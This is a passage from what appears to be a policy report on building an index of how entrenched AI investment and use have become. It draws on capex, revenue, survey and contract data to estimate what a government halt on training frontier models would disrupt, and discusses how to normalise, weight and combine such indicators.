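Suppliers have also started to finance their customers. AMD agreed to supply Anthropic with capacity and to buy up to $5 billion of its shares. Anthropic covers chip rent with $42 billion of notes connected with Broadcom, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The 9% interest compounds rather than being paid in cash, so if Anthropic used the full amount and repaid nothing for five years, the debt would reach about $65 billion (42 × 1.09⁵). A supplier that lends to a customer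 or buys its shares could lose both the sale and the investment in a halt.

### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI compares the hyperscalers' capex with their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests. It takes both figures directly from the coded data in SEC filings by the four companies above and Oracle, so anyone can repeat the calculation each quarter. Its capex figure includes only cash payments for property and equipment, so it omits new finance leases, which involve little cash at signing.

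From the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, capex grew by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by about 23%. The ratio of capex to cash flow therefore rose by about 38% a year (1.70 / 1.23 ≈ 1.38). If both trends continued, capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash-flow trend at a different date puts the crossover between the second and fourth quarters, and adjusting for seasonality delays it by about a quarter.

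The forecasts for individual companies have a larger error. The trends implied that Alphabet would begin spending more cash than it generated around the start of 2027, and Meta around the third quarter of that year, but Fitzgerald reports that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all did so in the third quarter of 2026. A single quarter doesn't establish a trend, and Alphabet had also paid a European fine and a large bill for inventory. Still, the four companies' combined free cash flow (what remains after capex) was $62 billion over twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

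Once capex exceeds cash flow, a company has to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's capex was 121% of its operating cash flow in the third quarter, and that it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before costs. The ratio of capex to operating cash flow is a simple way to track the pressure to raise outside money and the resulting exposure of savers and lenders.

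Epoch AI's physical series involve more guesswork. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The data run to mid-2026, a delay of only a few months. But chipmakers don't report their sales in units of computing power, so Epoch AI infers the number and type of chips from revenue and other evidence.

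The data centre estimates draw on satellite images, permits and company statements. In the September 2026 ranking, Colossus 2 came first, with an estimated 946 megawatts of power for computing equipment. The estimates can show whether a site exists and roughly how big it is, which a company's accounts usually can't. They don't show how much of the capacity goes to training new models rather than running existing ones.

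### What the build-out adds to GDP

Spending on data centres is a poor measure of how much the American economy depends on building them. The economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. In an economy of roughly $30 trillion, that is about $90 billion, less than half of what four companies spent in the third quarter.

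Imports explain most of the gap. GDP measures what a country produces, so if a company spends $100 billion on a data centre and $70 billion of that pays for foreign chips and equipment, the project directly adds only $30 billion to American GDP. Furman finds that most of the build-out's spending goes abroad. The gain in GDP is about 0.6%, including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom.

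Furman's estimate suggests that a halt would do less damage than the campaigner's claim that AI investment produced 20% to 40% of US growth in 2025 implies, though the estimate measures an effect on the level of GDP and the claim measures a share of one year's growth. The estimate is not an upper limit on the damage, because a sudden halt could also cause lenders to fail or share prices to fall by more than they had gained. Much of the loss from cancelled imports would fall on Taiwan and other suppliers.

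### The series worth using

Two series from company filings are good enough for an index. Designers can estimate the realised stock from cash capex, under several assumed asset lives. They can estimate the committed stock from non-cancellable commitments plus leases not yet begun, if they compare each company only with its own past and keep conditional contracts separate. The ratio of capex to operating cash flow is worth adding as a sign of how much the industry needs outside money. Epoch AI's chip series provides a check on all three because it doesn't depend on accounting rules.

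The index should exclude company guidance and announced plans. They change earlier than actual spending does, but companies can revise them freely, and an executive who wanted a halt to look impossible could raise the index by issuing a press release.

### What a halt order would do to the contracts

A ban on training more capable models would probably cancel fewer payments than its supporters might hope. American contract law can excuse a company when a government order makes its side of a contract impracticable, but this ban wouldn't stop Google from supplying computing capacity or Anthropic from paying for it. Anthropic could still use the capacity to run its existing models, so it would struggle to argue that the contract had lost its purpose.

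The terms of Anthropic's contracts suggest which commitments might survive a halt. Anthropic could give xAI notice and leave within 90 days. Much of the $213.8 billion in conditional deals might lapse, because suppliers would find it harder to borrow for new data centres. The $681.6 billion of firm commitments would remain due, at least on paper.

It is unclear whether Anthropic could pay. In the third quarter its annualized revenue was about $68 billion, and $65.5 billion of firm commitments were due within 12 months. From then until the end of 2030, scheduled payments average about $116 billion a year, including some that are conditional. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile so that it can meet its obligations if demand is weaker than expected. A halt could easily produce slower growth than that, especially as customers can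 leave. The computing bills would stay fixed, a mismatch that Kahn (2026) describes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, so Anthropic might lose that money when it needed it most.

If Anthropic couldn't pay, its suppliers, which would already have borrowed money and placed their own orders based on its promises, would have to accept less. The government could reduce the damage by suspending some payments or compensating suppliers, but it would then have to decide how much of the loss taxpayers should bear.

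## Data on revenue, use and replaceability

Revenue and usage data show what customers already do with AI, whereas contracts show what companies have promised to spend on it. A designer also needs to know how replaceable a service is, meaning how much its users would lose if it stopped or never improved. Two services with the same sales can differ enormously in replaceability, and there is less evidence on it than on contracts, revenue or use.

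### Epoch AI's record of company revenue

The best free source on developers' revenue is Epoch AI's *AI companies*, a dataset that also covers the funding, staff, users and computing costs of companies near the frontier. Epoch AI collects the figures from company statements and press reports, and last updated them on 23 November 2026 (Epoch AI, *Leading AI companies*). Each revenue entry has a date, a type, a source link and a confidence rating (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025, *AI Companies Documentation*). OpenAI's 2022 revenue of $28 million, for example, is rated only "likely" because it comes from a press report.

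The data on AI companies has large gaps. Epoch AI has no formal rule for choosing companies, and it left out Alibaba for lack of data. For revenue, it has so far focused on companies that do little besides AI, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Google earns money from AI through search, advertising and cloud services, so most of that income is not reported anywhere as AI revenue. The gap in Chinese data matters less for now, because Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

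Most of the headline figures are annualised, which means that someone has multiplied a recent month's revenue by 12 or a quarter's by four. For a fast-growing company, the result is much higher than the revenue of any actual year. If revenue grows at a steady rate and ends the year G times higher than it began, the annualised figure at the end of December exceeds that year's revenue by a factor of

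G ln G / (G − 1)

With fivefold growth (G = 5), the factor is 2.0. Anthropic had annualised revenue of more than $9 billion around the end of 2025 but took in about $4.6 billion during the year, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Wallstreetcn. Both figures were right, but the main revenue column in Epoch AI's dataset can hold either kind, so a designer who doesn't filter by type could make Anthropic's sales appear to halve.

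### Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026

Anthropic's figures come from its prospectus, as Rijo reports. OpenAI doesn't publish accounts, so its figures come from what it told investors. In *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, Dina (2026) collects these figures from several newspapers.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | about $10 billion |
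| Change from the second quarter | +47% | almost +50% |
| Third quarter × 4 | $68 billion | $40 billion |
| Annualised revenue at the end of September | not published | about $50 billion |
| Sales through cloud partners | counted in full | only OpenAI's share of some |

OpenAI's annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). If it stays there through December, fourth-quarter revenue will be about $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third quarter, even though monthly sales will not have grown since September. An index based on quarterly totals would therefore keep rising for three months after growth stopped.

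The last row of the table makes the companies hard to compare. When a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's models through a cloud company, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and treats the cloud company's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. According to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026), a widely reported figure of $70 billion for OpenAI's annualized revenue came from an attempt to restate its sales by Anthropic's method. By OpenAI's own method, the figure was $50 billion.

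No single conversion factor would fix this, because the restatement added 40% to OpenAI's revenue, while the opposite change would cut Anthropic's by only about 8%. In 2025 Anthropic made 47% of its sales through Amazon and Google and paid them roughly 16% of that revenue, or $351 million, according to 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese summary of a Reuters report on the draft prospectus. Investors who tried to put both companies on the same basis decided that they lacked the information. As with purchase commitments, a designer should compare each company only with its own past.

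The same caution applies to Epoch AI's best-known total. *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026) puts the two companies' combined annualised revenue at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. The growth is far too large for accounting differences to explain, but the $105 billion is only approximate.

### Payments that circulate within the industry

Amazon and Google each invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. Money that moves between such companies can raise the industry's total revenue without any new customer.

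Suppose outside customers pay a developer $30 billion a year. A cloud company invests another $10 billion in the developer, which spends the whole $40 billion on that company's computing. The cloud company then buys $25 billion of chips from a chipmaker. The three companies report revenue of 30 + 40 + 25 = $95 billion, although outside customers paid only $30 billion. Most of the excess is ordinary double counting along a supply chain, but $10 billion of it is the cloud company's own investment coming back as revenue.

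The revenue is real, because the computers exist and the developer uses them, but it isn't evidence that anyone outside the industry relies on AI. A halt would still put the investment at risk, so it belongs with the figures on exposed savings and credit.

Adding AI developers' sales to cloud companies' "AI revenue" would count some money twice. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, almost 60% of its revenue. Whatever part of this it paid to Amazon, Google and Microsoft also appears in their cloud revenue, so the combined figure would overstate demand by billions of dollars a quarter.

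A smaller overlap arises when companies build products on other companies' models. MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue* describes a database of 34 start-ups with combined annualised revenue of nearly $80 billion. One is Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several developers. If a programmer pays Cursor $20 and Cursor pays Anthropic $12 of that, the total rises by $32. Anthropic and OpenAI account for about 89% of the $80 billion, so the overlap is at most about $9 billion, unless the other start-ups pay developers more than they earn.

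### What official surveys count as use

Revenue doesn't capture free use of AI or the use of AI inside products that customers would have bought anyway. Surveys can cover both, but their results depend heavily on the question asked.

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples about 1.2 million employers, split into groups, with a different group answering every two weeks. From September 2023 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7% to about 10% by the autumn of 2025. Late that year the Bureau changed the question to ask about use in any of the business's functions, and the share rose to 17–18%.

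The new question is better because a plumber who uses a chatbot to write invoices might well have answered no to the old one. But the results from the two questions are not directly comparable. The new wording raised the reported rate of AI use by about seven percentage points within weeks, a larger increase than two years of actual growth had produced under the old wording. An index that joined the two series without adjustment would show its steepest rise in a month when businesses may not have changed their use of AI.

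The usual fix is to ask similar businesses both questions at the same time and scale the old series by the ratio of the answers. Here the ratio is about 17.5 / 10 = 1.75, which would turn the 3.7% of 2023 into 6.5%. This assumes the ratio stayed constant, but it may well have been lower in 2023, when fewer office workers used chatbots, or higher, if early users mostly applied AI to paperwork. Starting a new series in late 2025 is safer, even though it loses two years of data.

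Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, surveys businesses with ten or more employees every year. The survey lists several AI technologies, such as software that recognises speech or generates text, and counts a business as using AI if it uses at least one. The share of such businesses was 13.5% in 2024 and 20.0% in 2025. The OECD's database of business use gives 20.2% for 2025. The OECD takes its figures from national surveys, including the ones that Eurostat co-ordinates, so the close match is weaker confirmation than a match between independent sources would be.

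### Why private trackers give higher figures

Ramp, an American company that provides payment cards and pays bills for businesses, publishes a monthly AI Index based on what its customers buy. About 45% of them were paying for AI products in late 2025. Payment records are quicker than a survey and don't rely on memory. However, Ramp's customers are more likely than most businesses to be young technology companies. Its records also miss free tools and don't show whether anybody uses a subscription after buying it.

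| Measure | What counts as use | Which businesses | Share, late 2025 or the year 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, old question | Producing goods or services, last two weeks | US employers of any size | about 10% |
| Census Bureau, new question | Any business function, last two weeks | US employers of any size | 17–18% |
| Eurostat | At least one listed technology | EU businesses with ten or more employees | 20.0% |
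| Ramp | Paying for an AI product | Ramp's US customers | about 45% |

The McKinsey survey in the Stanford report gives 88% for the same year. Much of the spread probably comes from the size of the businesses surveyed. In a country with 90 small businesses of 10 people each and 10 large ones of 1,000 each, if 9 small and 8 large businesses use AI, only 17% of businesses use it, but those businesses employ 74% of workers (8,090 of 10,900). A survey that mostly reaches large companies will produce a figure closer to 74%. For an index, the share of workers at businesses that use AI is more informative than the share of businesses, because a national bank loses more than a bakery when its software stops.

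Estimates of individual use also differ. A survey by researchers working with the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that 54.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI by August 2025, almost twice the U.S. figure in the Stanford report's country ranking.

Developers also publish usage figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) records 700 million weekly users of ChatGPT in August 2025 and more than three billion messages a day, or about four a day for each weekly user. But message counts are becoming a poor measure of reliance. They could fall while reliance grows, because someone who used to send forty short questions may now give one instruction to an agent that works for hours.

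### What customers would lose by leaving

Suppose a model is worth $100 a month to an accountant, a rival's model $90 and the accountant's old software $40. If the model's developer shuts down, the accountant switches to the rival and loses $10 a month. If governments withdraw all such models, the accountant goes back to the old software and loses $60 a month. If only the development of new models halts, the accountant loses nothing this month, because the current model keeps running, but misses whatever next year's model would have added. Most evidence on replaceability concerns the first case, where one developer's model disappears and its rivals remain.

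Anthropic's customers can leave easily. Kahn reports from the prospectus that much of its revenue comes without a long-term commitment, and that its contracts let customers cut their use or terminate with little or no notice. About 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) also describes customer arrangements awaiting revenue recognition, meaning sales under contract that the company has yet to record. These stood at about $10.8 billion in June, less than two months of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Anthropic's firm commitments to suppliers were about 63 times as large, at $682 billion.

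Customers are free to leave, but so far they have mostly bought more. Rijo puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, which means that the customers of a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total. This figure doesn't show how many customers left. If ten customers each paid $1 million and three of them left, retention would still be 900% if the other seven now paid $90 million between them.

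Contract length could become a useful data series. Anthropic has begun offering discounts to customers who commit to fixed minimum payments over several years. If its contracted sales grew from two months' worth of revenue to two years' worth, customers' financial commitments would show that they expect to keep needing the service. However, they would be committing to one supplier, and might do so even if its model never improved.

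Some evidence suggests that switching between developers is easy. Two customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) reports that some investors suspect they were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Nobody has confirmed this, but both tools already let users choose among several developers' models, so either could move its spending quickly. Anthropic's price cuts also suggest that switching is easy, because companies rarely cut prices for customers who can't leave. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced the company's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

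In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes treats deep integration with customers as something Anthropic has yet to achieve. An executive quoted in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) calls the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models "existential". The same article cites Ramp data in which Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers in April 2026, but this doesn't prove that businesses switched, since a business can pay both.

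Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to a period when rivals had better models. If so, customers care a lot about having the best model available, but they might still lose less in a halt than this suggests. A customer who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI for a slightly better model gains an edge over competitors who don't switch, whereas a halt would deny the next improvement to all of them at once.

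The price premium for new models would be a more direct measure. If customers pay twice as much for this year's model as for last year's when both are on sale, the improvement is worth at least the difference to them. A designer could collect list prices from developers' websites every month, but these would not show discounts to large customers, and developers often retire old models before the comparison becomes useful.

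### Evidence from bans and lost skills

In 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month after the country's privacy regulator intervened. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used records of more than 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub to compare the output of programmers in Italy and elsewhere in Europe. Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. Use of tools to bypass the block rose at the same time, so part of the recovery may have come from programmers regaining access.

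The result is a reason not to infer much from short outages. They can overstate the loss, because people spend the first hours waiting for the service to return and only later find another way to work. An outage can also understate the loss, because staff still remember how to do the job themselves. Programmers in early 2023 had used ChatGPT for only a few months, while a ban in 2026 would affect people who hand over whole tasks to agents. A designer could repeat the comparison whenever a large service fails, because developers publish their outage times and GitHub's activity is public.

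Medicine supplies some evidence of fading skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI software for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations without the software, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. Any loss of skill would also be a harm of withdrawing AI tools already in use, rather than of halting further development.

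Employers may also stop keeping people who could take over from AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records to show that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since the spread of generative AI. Payroll data arrive monthly and cover millions of people, so this measure could be published regularly. A second source would still be needed to establish the cause of any decline, because higher interest rates and earlier overhiring also reduced recruitment in software.

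### What is missing on defence and infrastructure

Public data don't show which military and intelligence systems rely on frontier models, how often people use them, or whether units still train to work without them. Classified contracts are absent, and published ones often give only a maximum value. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even the full $200 million is only about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in a single quarter, so an index weighted by revenue would give the contract very little weight, even if the work included planning operations.

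One public order gives a rough idea of replacement time. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and some, including the Pentagon, were given six months to phase them out. This was a political deadline for replacing one supplier when others were available, so it is weak evidence of how long the armed forces would need to adapt to working without any comparable AI model.

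Critical infrastructure is also poorly documented. No public register lists the electricity grids, water utilities, hospitals and payment systems that depend on a frontier model, or the fallback each one has. The Census survey leaves out government agencies, and it would count a power company that uses AI to draft emails the same as one that uses it to balance the grid.

Leaving all this out makes an index too low and can distort its trend. Suppose that the visible loss from withdrawing AI rises from 80 to 100 over two years while the hidden loss in defence and infrastructure rises from 20 to 60. The index would show growth of 25%, but the total loss would have grown by 60%. If military use grew more slowly than civilian use, the index could instead overstate growth, and nobody outside government can check which is happening. Estimating the hidden loss from civilian data would require assuming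 how the two are related, which is the very thing that is unknown. A designer should leave the category blank, label the total as civilian, and reject any claim that a low score means the armed forces could manage without AI.

### Why a halt would leave most of this in place

Revenue and use measure reliance on existing models, so they belong in an index of withdrawal. But a halt could still reduce them, because investors pay for part of today's use. Dina reports that OpenAI's adjusted operating margin was −109% in the third quarter, meaning it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* likewise describes AI use as still partly subsidised. Investors accept such losses because they expect better models and larger sales later. A halt would save a developer the cost of training, but the developer might also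 lose its investors and have to raise prices. Some customers would then stop using the service, even though no government had restricted it.

A designer can estimate the effect of a halt from a developer's accounts by checking whether its revenue covers the cost of running its existing models, excluding spending on new ones. If it does, the service could probably survive a halt at today's prices. If it doesn't, the shortfall belongs in the halt index, and the revenue stays in the withdrawal index.

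## Turning the indicators into one number

AI data come in dollars, percentages and gigawatts, so combining them into one number requires putting them on a common scale and deciding how much each should count. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is a widely used guide. Six of its ten steps matter most here: developing a framework, selecting data, handling missing data, normalising, weighting and aggregating (which it treats as one step), and analysing uncertainty.

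The handbook mainly covers comparisons between countries, and the OECD left a fuller treatment of time series to future editions. An entrenchment index would follow one industry from year to year, and several of the standard methods are unreliable when there is only one industry to measure and nearly every series is rising.

### Framework, selection and missing data

In its simplest form, the index at date t is a weighted sum:

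E(t) = w₁I₁(t) + w₂I₂(t) + … + wₙIₙ(t)

Here Iᵢ(t) is indicator i on the common scale and wᵢ is its weight. The framework is the definition that determines which indicators belong in the sum. The OECD criticises indices that mix inputs with outputs, such as an innovation index that adds research spending to new products. Separating the two is hard here because a data centre is both an input to the AI industry and part of what a halt would devalue. A better test is to include an indicator only if it clearly represents a specific loss that a halt would cause.

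The choice of indicators should start from what is worth measuring rather than from what data are available. For entrenchment, hardly any of what is worth measuring is available. Nobody publishes the share of each data centre's earnings that depends on newer models, for example, so the designer has to use a proxy such as capital spending. The handbook suggests checking proxies against the real quantity where data permit, but no such data exist here.

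An available series can also hide most of the variation that matters. Ramp (2026) reports that among its customers that pay for AI, the median firm spends $15.70 per employee a month, while the top 1% spend a median of about $9,570. The share of businesses that pay for AI counts both kinds of firm equally.

Missing data are a small problem if the gaps are random and a serious one if companies withhold bad news. No statistical test can establish that the missing values themselves caused the gaps. If a series grows steadily, a designer can fill a gap between two known values with their geometric mean:

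x(t) = √(x(t − 1) × x(t + 1))

Anthropic's revenue shows that this kind of estimate is fairly safe for filling a gap in the past, but not for guessing the latest value, which readers will care about most. The company took in about $4.6 billion in 2025 and was earning about $9 billion a year by the end of it. Steady growth that fits both figures implies revenue of about $1.3 billion in the third quarter of 2025, which is within 10% of the $1.4 billion reported in Nolan's article in *Fortune*. But the same growth rate, about 4.65-fold a year, would have put revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $6.5 billion, and the actual figure was $16.96 billion.

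### Putting the series on a common scale

The most common method, min-max scaling, gives the lowest value a score of 0 and the highest a score of 1:

I(t) = (x(t) − x_min) / (x_max − x_min)

Under min-max scaling, a rising series with only two dates scores 0 and then 1, whether it grew by 1% or a thousandfold. More dates help, but a growing series has no natural maximum, so each new high changes earlier scores. The four hyperscalers' quarterly capex rose from about $114 billion to $210 billion in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so the 2026 figure scores 1. If capex reaches $300 billion a year later, the score for 2026 drops to (210 − 114) / (300 − 114) = 0.52.

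Standardisation, or z-scores, subtracts the series' mean and divides by its standard deviation:

I(t) = (x(t) − mean) / standard deviation

With only two dates, z-scores always turn a rising series into −1 and then +1, however much it rose. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, write that z-scores also make successive editions of an index hard to compare, because the mean and standard deviation change as new data arrive.

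Fixed end points, like those of the Human Development Index, avoid both problems for a time. A life expectancy of 85 is a reasonable upper limit for a country, but capex has no equivalent. If the designer set the limit at $500 billion a quarter and capex kept growing by 84% a year, it would pass the limit in early 2028. The designer would then have to either stop counting the growth or raise the limit, which would lower every earlier score.

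A logarithmic scale postpones this problem:

I(t) = ln(x(t) / x_min) / ln(x_max / x_min)

On a logarithmic scale, each doubling adds the same number of points, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line and a slowdown is easy to see. But the scale treats a rise from $1 billion to $2 billion as equal to a rise from $100 billion to $200 billion, although the second puts a hundred times as much extra money at risk. Logarithms therefore don't suit a loss measured in dollars. They suit things that matter less as they become common, and the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, the handbook's main example, uses them for telephones and electricity.

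Dividing by GDP adjusts for how large a loss an economy can bear. For example, $210 billion a quarter is $840 billion a year, or about 2.8% of a $30 trillion economy. However, the ratio rises when GDP falls, so a recession would make AI look more entrenched even if spending on it stayed the same. The ratio is also not a share of GDP, since much of the money pays for imports, which GDP excludes.

The last option is to set each series to 100 in a base year:

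I(t) = 100 × x(t) / x(base)

Measuring each series relative to a base year is easy to understand and needs no upper limit, but the choice of base year can change how fast an average of several series appears to grow.

### Choosing the weights

Most composite indices give every indicator the same weight, wᵢ = 1/n. The weight of each subject then depends on how many series the designer happened to find for it. An index with four series on investment and one on bank lending gives investment 80% of the weight. If the designer first averages the investment series and then weights the two subjects equally, investment gets 50%.

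Experts could set the weights instead. In a method called budget allocation, each expert distributes 100 points among the indicators, and the designer averages the results. The OECD considers it best for at most 10 to 12 indicators, because longer lists overtax the experts. The choice of experts would also matter for this index, because campaigners for a halt and lobbyists against one might both want a higher score, or both a lower one, for opposite reasons.

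Experts may also misunderstand what they are being asked. In a weighted sum, the weights determine how much of one indicator offsets a given amount of another. Suppose capex runs from 0 to $500 billion a quarter, Anthropic's revenue from 0 to $100 billion, and business use from 0% to 100%. With equal weights, $5 billion of capex counts the same as $1 billion of revenue or one percentage point of business use. An expert who thinks all three are equally important might well reject those trade-offs.

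**Principal components** take the weights from the data. The method standardises each series and then finds the weighted sum that varies most, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. If every pair of n series has the same positive correlation r, the weights come out equal and the sum accounts for this share of the total variance:

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For three series with pairwise correlations of 0.98, the first principal component explains 98.7% of the variance. This does not prove that one hidden quantity, entrenchment, lies behind all three. Any two series that grow at constant rates have perfectly correlated logarithms, because each logarithm is a straight line when plotted against time, so their first principal component measures little more than the date. For example, if AI capex grew by 84% a year and sales of an unrelated product grew by 20%, their logarithms would be perfectly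 correlated.

Using growth rates instead of levels removes the trend but leaves only 14 quarterly changes between the first quarter of 2023 and the third quarter of 2026. The handbook warns against this kind of analysis when the sample is small compared with the number of indicators. The method also gives the least weight to series that don't move with the others, and military reliance might well be one of them. Paruolo and colleagues object that weights chosen to maximise variance don't reflect anyone's view of what matters and are hard to explain. They note that a simpler method replaced it in an index of product market regulation.

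### Stated weights and real influence

Paruolo and colleagues also found that an indicator's weight is a poor guide to its influence on the total. They measure influence by the squared correlation between the indicator and the total. In their example, a dean rates academics on publications, teaching and administration and gives each a weight of one third, but the three may still differ in their influence on the total.

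| Case | Publications | Teaching | Administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated weight | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Influence if publications have seven times the variance of the others | 0.778 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Influence if variances are equal but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 | 0.227 | 0.657 | 0.657 |

When publications vary much more than teaching and administration, they have most of the influence on the result. (The paper gives teaching and administration values of 0.016 each, but its own assumptions imply 0.111.) When the variances are equal but good teachers also tend to be good administrators, publications matter about a third as much as either of the other two. Paruolo and colleagues examined six real indices, including the Human Development Index and two university rankings, and found that stated weights hardly ever matched real influence. Often no set of positive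 weights would have produced the influence that the developers claimed.

The handbook contains two replies to this. One is that weights in a sum are trade-offs rather than measures of importance, so a mismatch may show only that readers have misunderstood the weights. That reply is weak when developers present the weights as measures of importance, as Paruolo and colleagues say they do. The better reply is that correlated indicators can measure different things, so a designer can't tell from statistics alone whether counting both is a mistake. In one index of e-business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, but a designer might still have good reason to count both fully.

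### Whether a weak obstacle can offset a strong one

Compensability is the degree to which a low score on one indicator can offset a high score on another. Suppose that two obstacles to a halt score 0.9 and 0.1 in one country and 0.5 each in another. Four rules for combining them, with equal weights where weights apply, give very different answers:

| Rule | Formula for scores a and b | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
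|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (a + b) / 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean | √(a × b) | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Maximum | the larger of a and b | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| At least one blocks | 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) | 0.91 | 0.75 |

The arithmetic mean lets a high score on one indicator fully offset a low score on another, so the two countries tie. The geometric mean penalises uneven scores. That suits the Human Development Index, where a high score is good and a high income should not hide very poor schooling. In an entrenchment index a high score is an obstacle, so the penalty would understate entrenchment. If one obstacle scored 1 and the other 0, the geometric mean would be 0, which would imply that a halt was easy.

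If one strong obstacle is enough to block a halt, the maximum score is the natural choice. Suppose the legislature and the armed forces can each block a halt alone, and a country scores 0.9 for resistance from one and 0.1 for resistance from the other. A halt is hard to achieve there, because winning over the weaker opponent achieves almost nothing. But the maximum ignores every other obstacle, so a country scoring 0.9 on both would get the same result.

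The last rule in the table distinguishes them. If each score is the chance that an obstacle blocks a halt, and the obstacles are independent, the rule gives the chance that at least one blocks it. Two obstacles that each score 0.9 give a combined score of 0.99. The vulnerability index of Pirrone and colleagues has the same form, with weights added. But real obstacles are not independent, since fear of a recession would affect both lenders and legislators. More importantly, nobody knows what level of capex corresponds to a 90% chance of blocking a halt.

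The maximum is also the wrong rule for losses of the same kind. If bondholders would lose $50 billion and shareholders another $50 billion, the combined loss is $100 billion, but the maximum is only $50 billion. The most defensible design adds the losses within each group that could block a halt, then applies the maximum, or the "at least one" rule, across the groups.

### A prototype for two quarters

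A small prototype shows how much these choices matter. It compares the third quarters of 2025 and 2026 using capex, revenue and business use. Revenue and use mostly measure how hard withdrawal would be, so the prototype tests the arithmetic and does not estimate entrenchment.

| Input | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Growth factor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft | $114.1 billion (210 / 1.84) | $210 billion | 1.84 | Fitzgerald |
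| Anthropic's revenue | $1.4 billion | $16.96 billion | 12.11 | Nolan; Rijo |
| Businesses on Ramp that pay for AI, in September | 43.8% (55.9 − 12.1) | 55.9% | 1.276 | Ramp |

The 2025 figure for business use matches the one first published. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* gave 44.8% for October 2025, up 0.9 points, which implies 43.9% for September. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that the series leaves out AI features inside other software.

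The Census Bureau's survey is more representative, but it can't supply comparable figures for both dates because the Bureau broadened its question in November 2025 (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied, 2026) gives 17.3% for early November 2025 and 24.6% for late September 2026, both under the broader question. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports that since 19 October an executive order has made the Bureau ask businesses about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this was formerly called AI. The new wording may cause another break in the series.

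*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) points out that surveys and payment records cover different populations and count different things, so their percentages can't be combined into one adoption rate.

The simplest version sets each series to 100 in 2025 and takes the arithmetic mean. The 2026 values are 184, 1,211 and 128, so the index is (184 + 1,211 + 128) / 3 = 508. The geometric mean is 100 times the cube root of 1.84 × 12.11 × 1.276, or 305.

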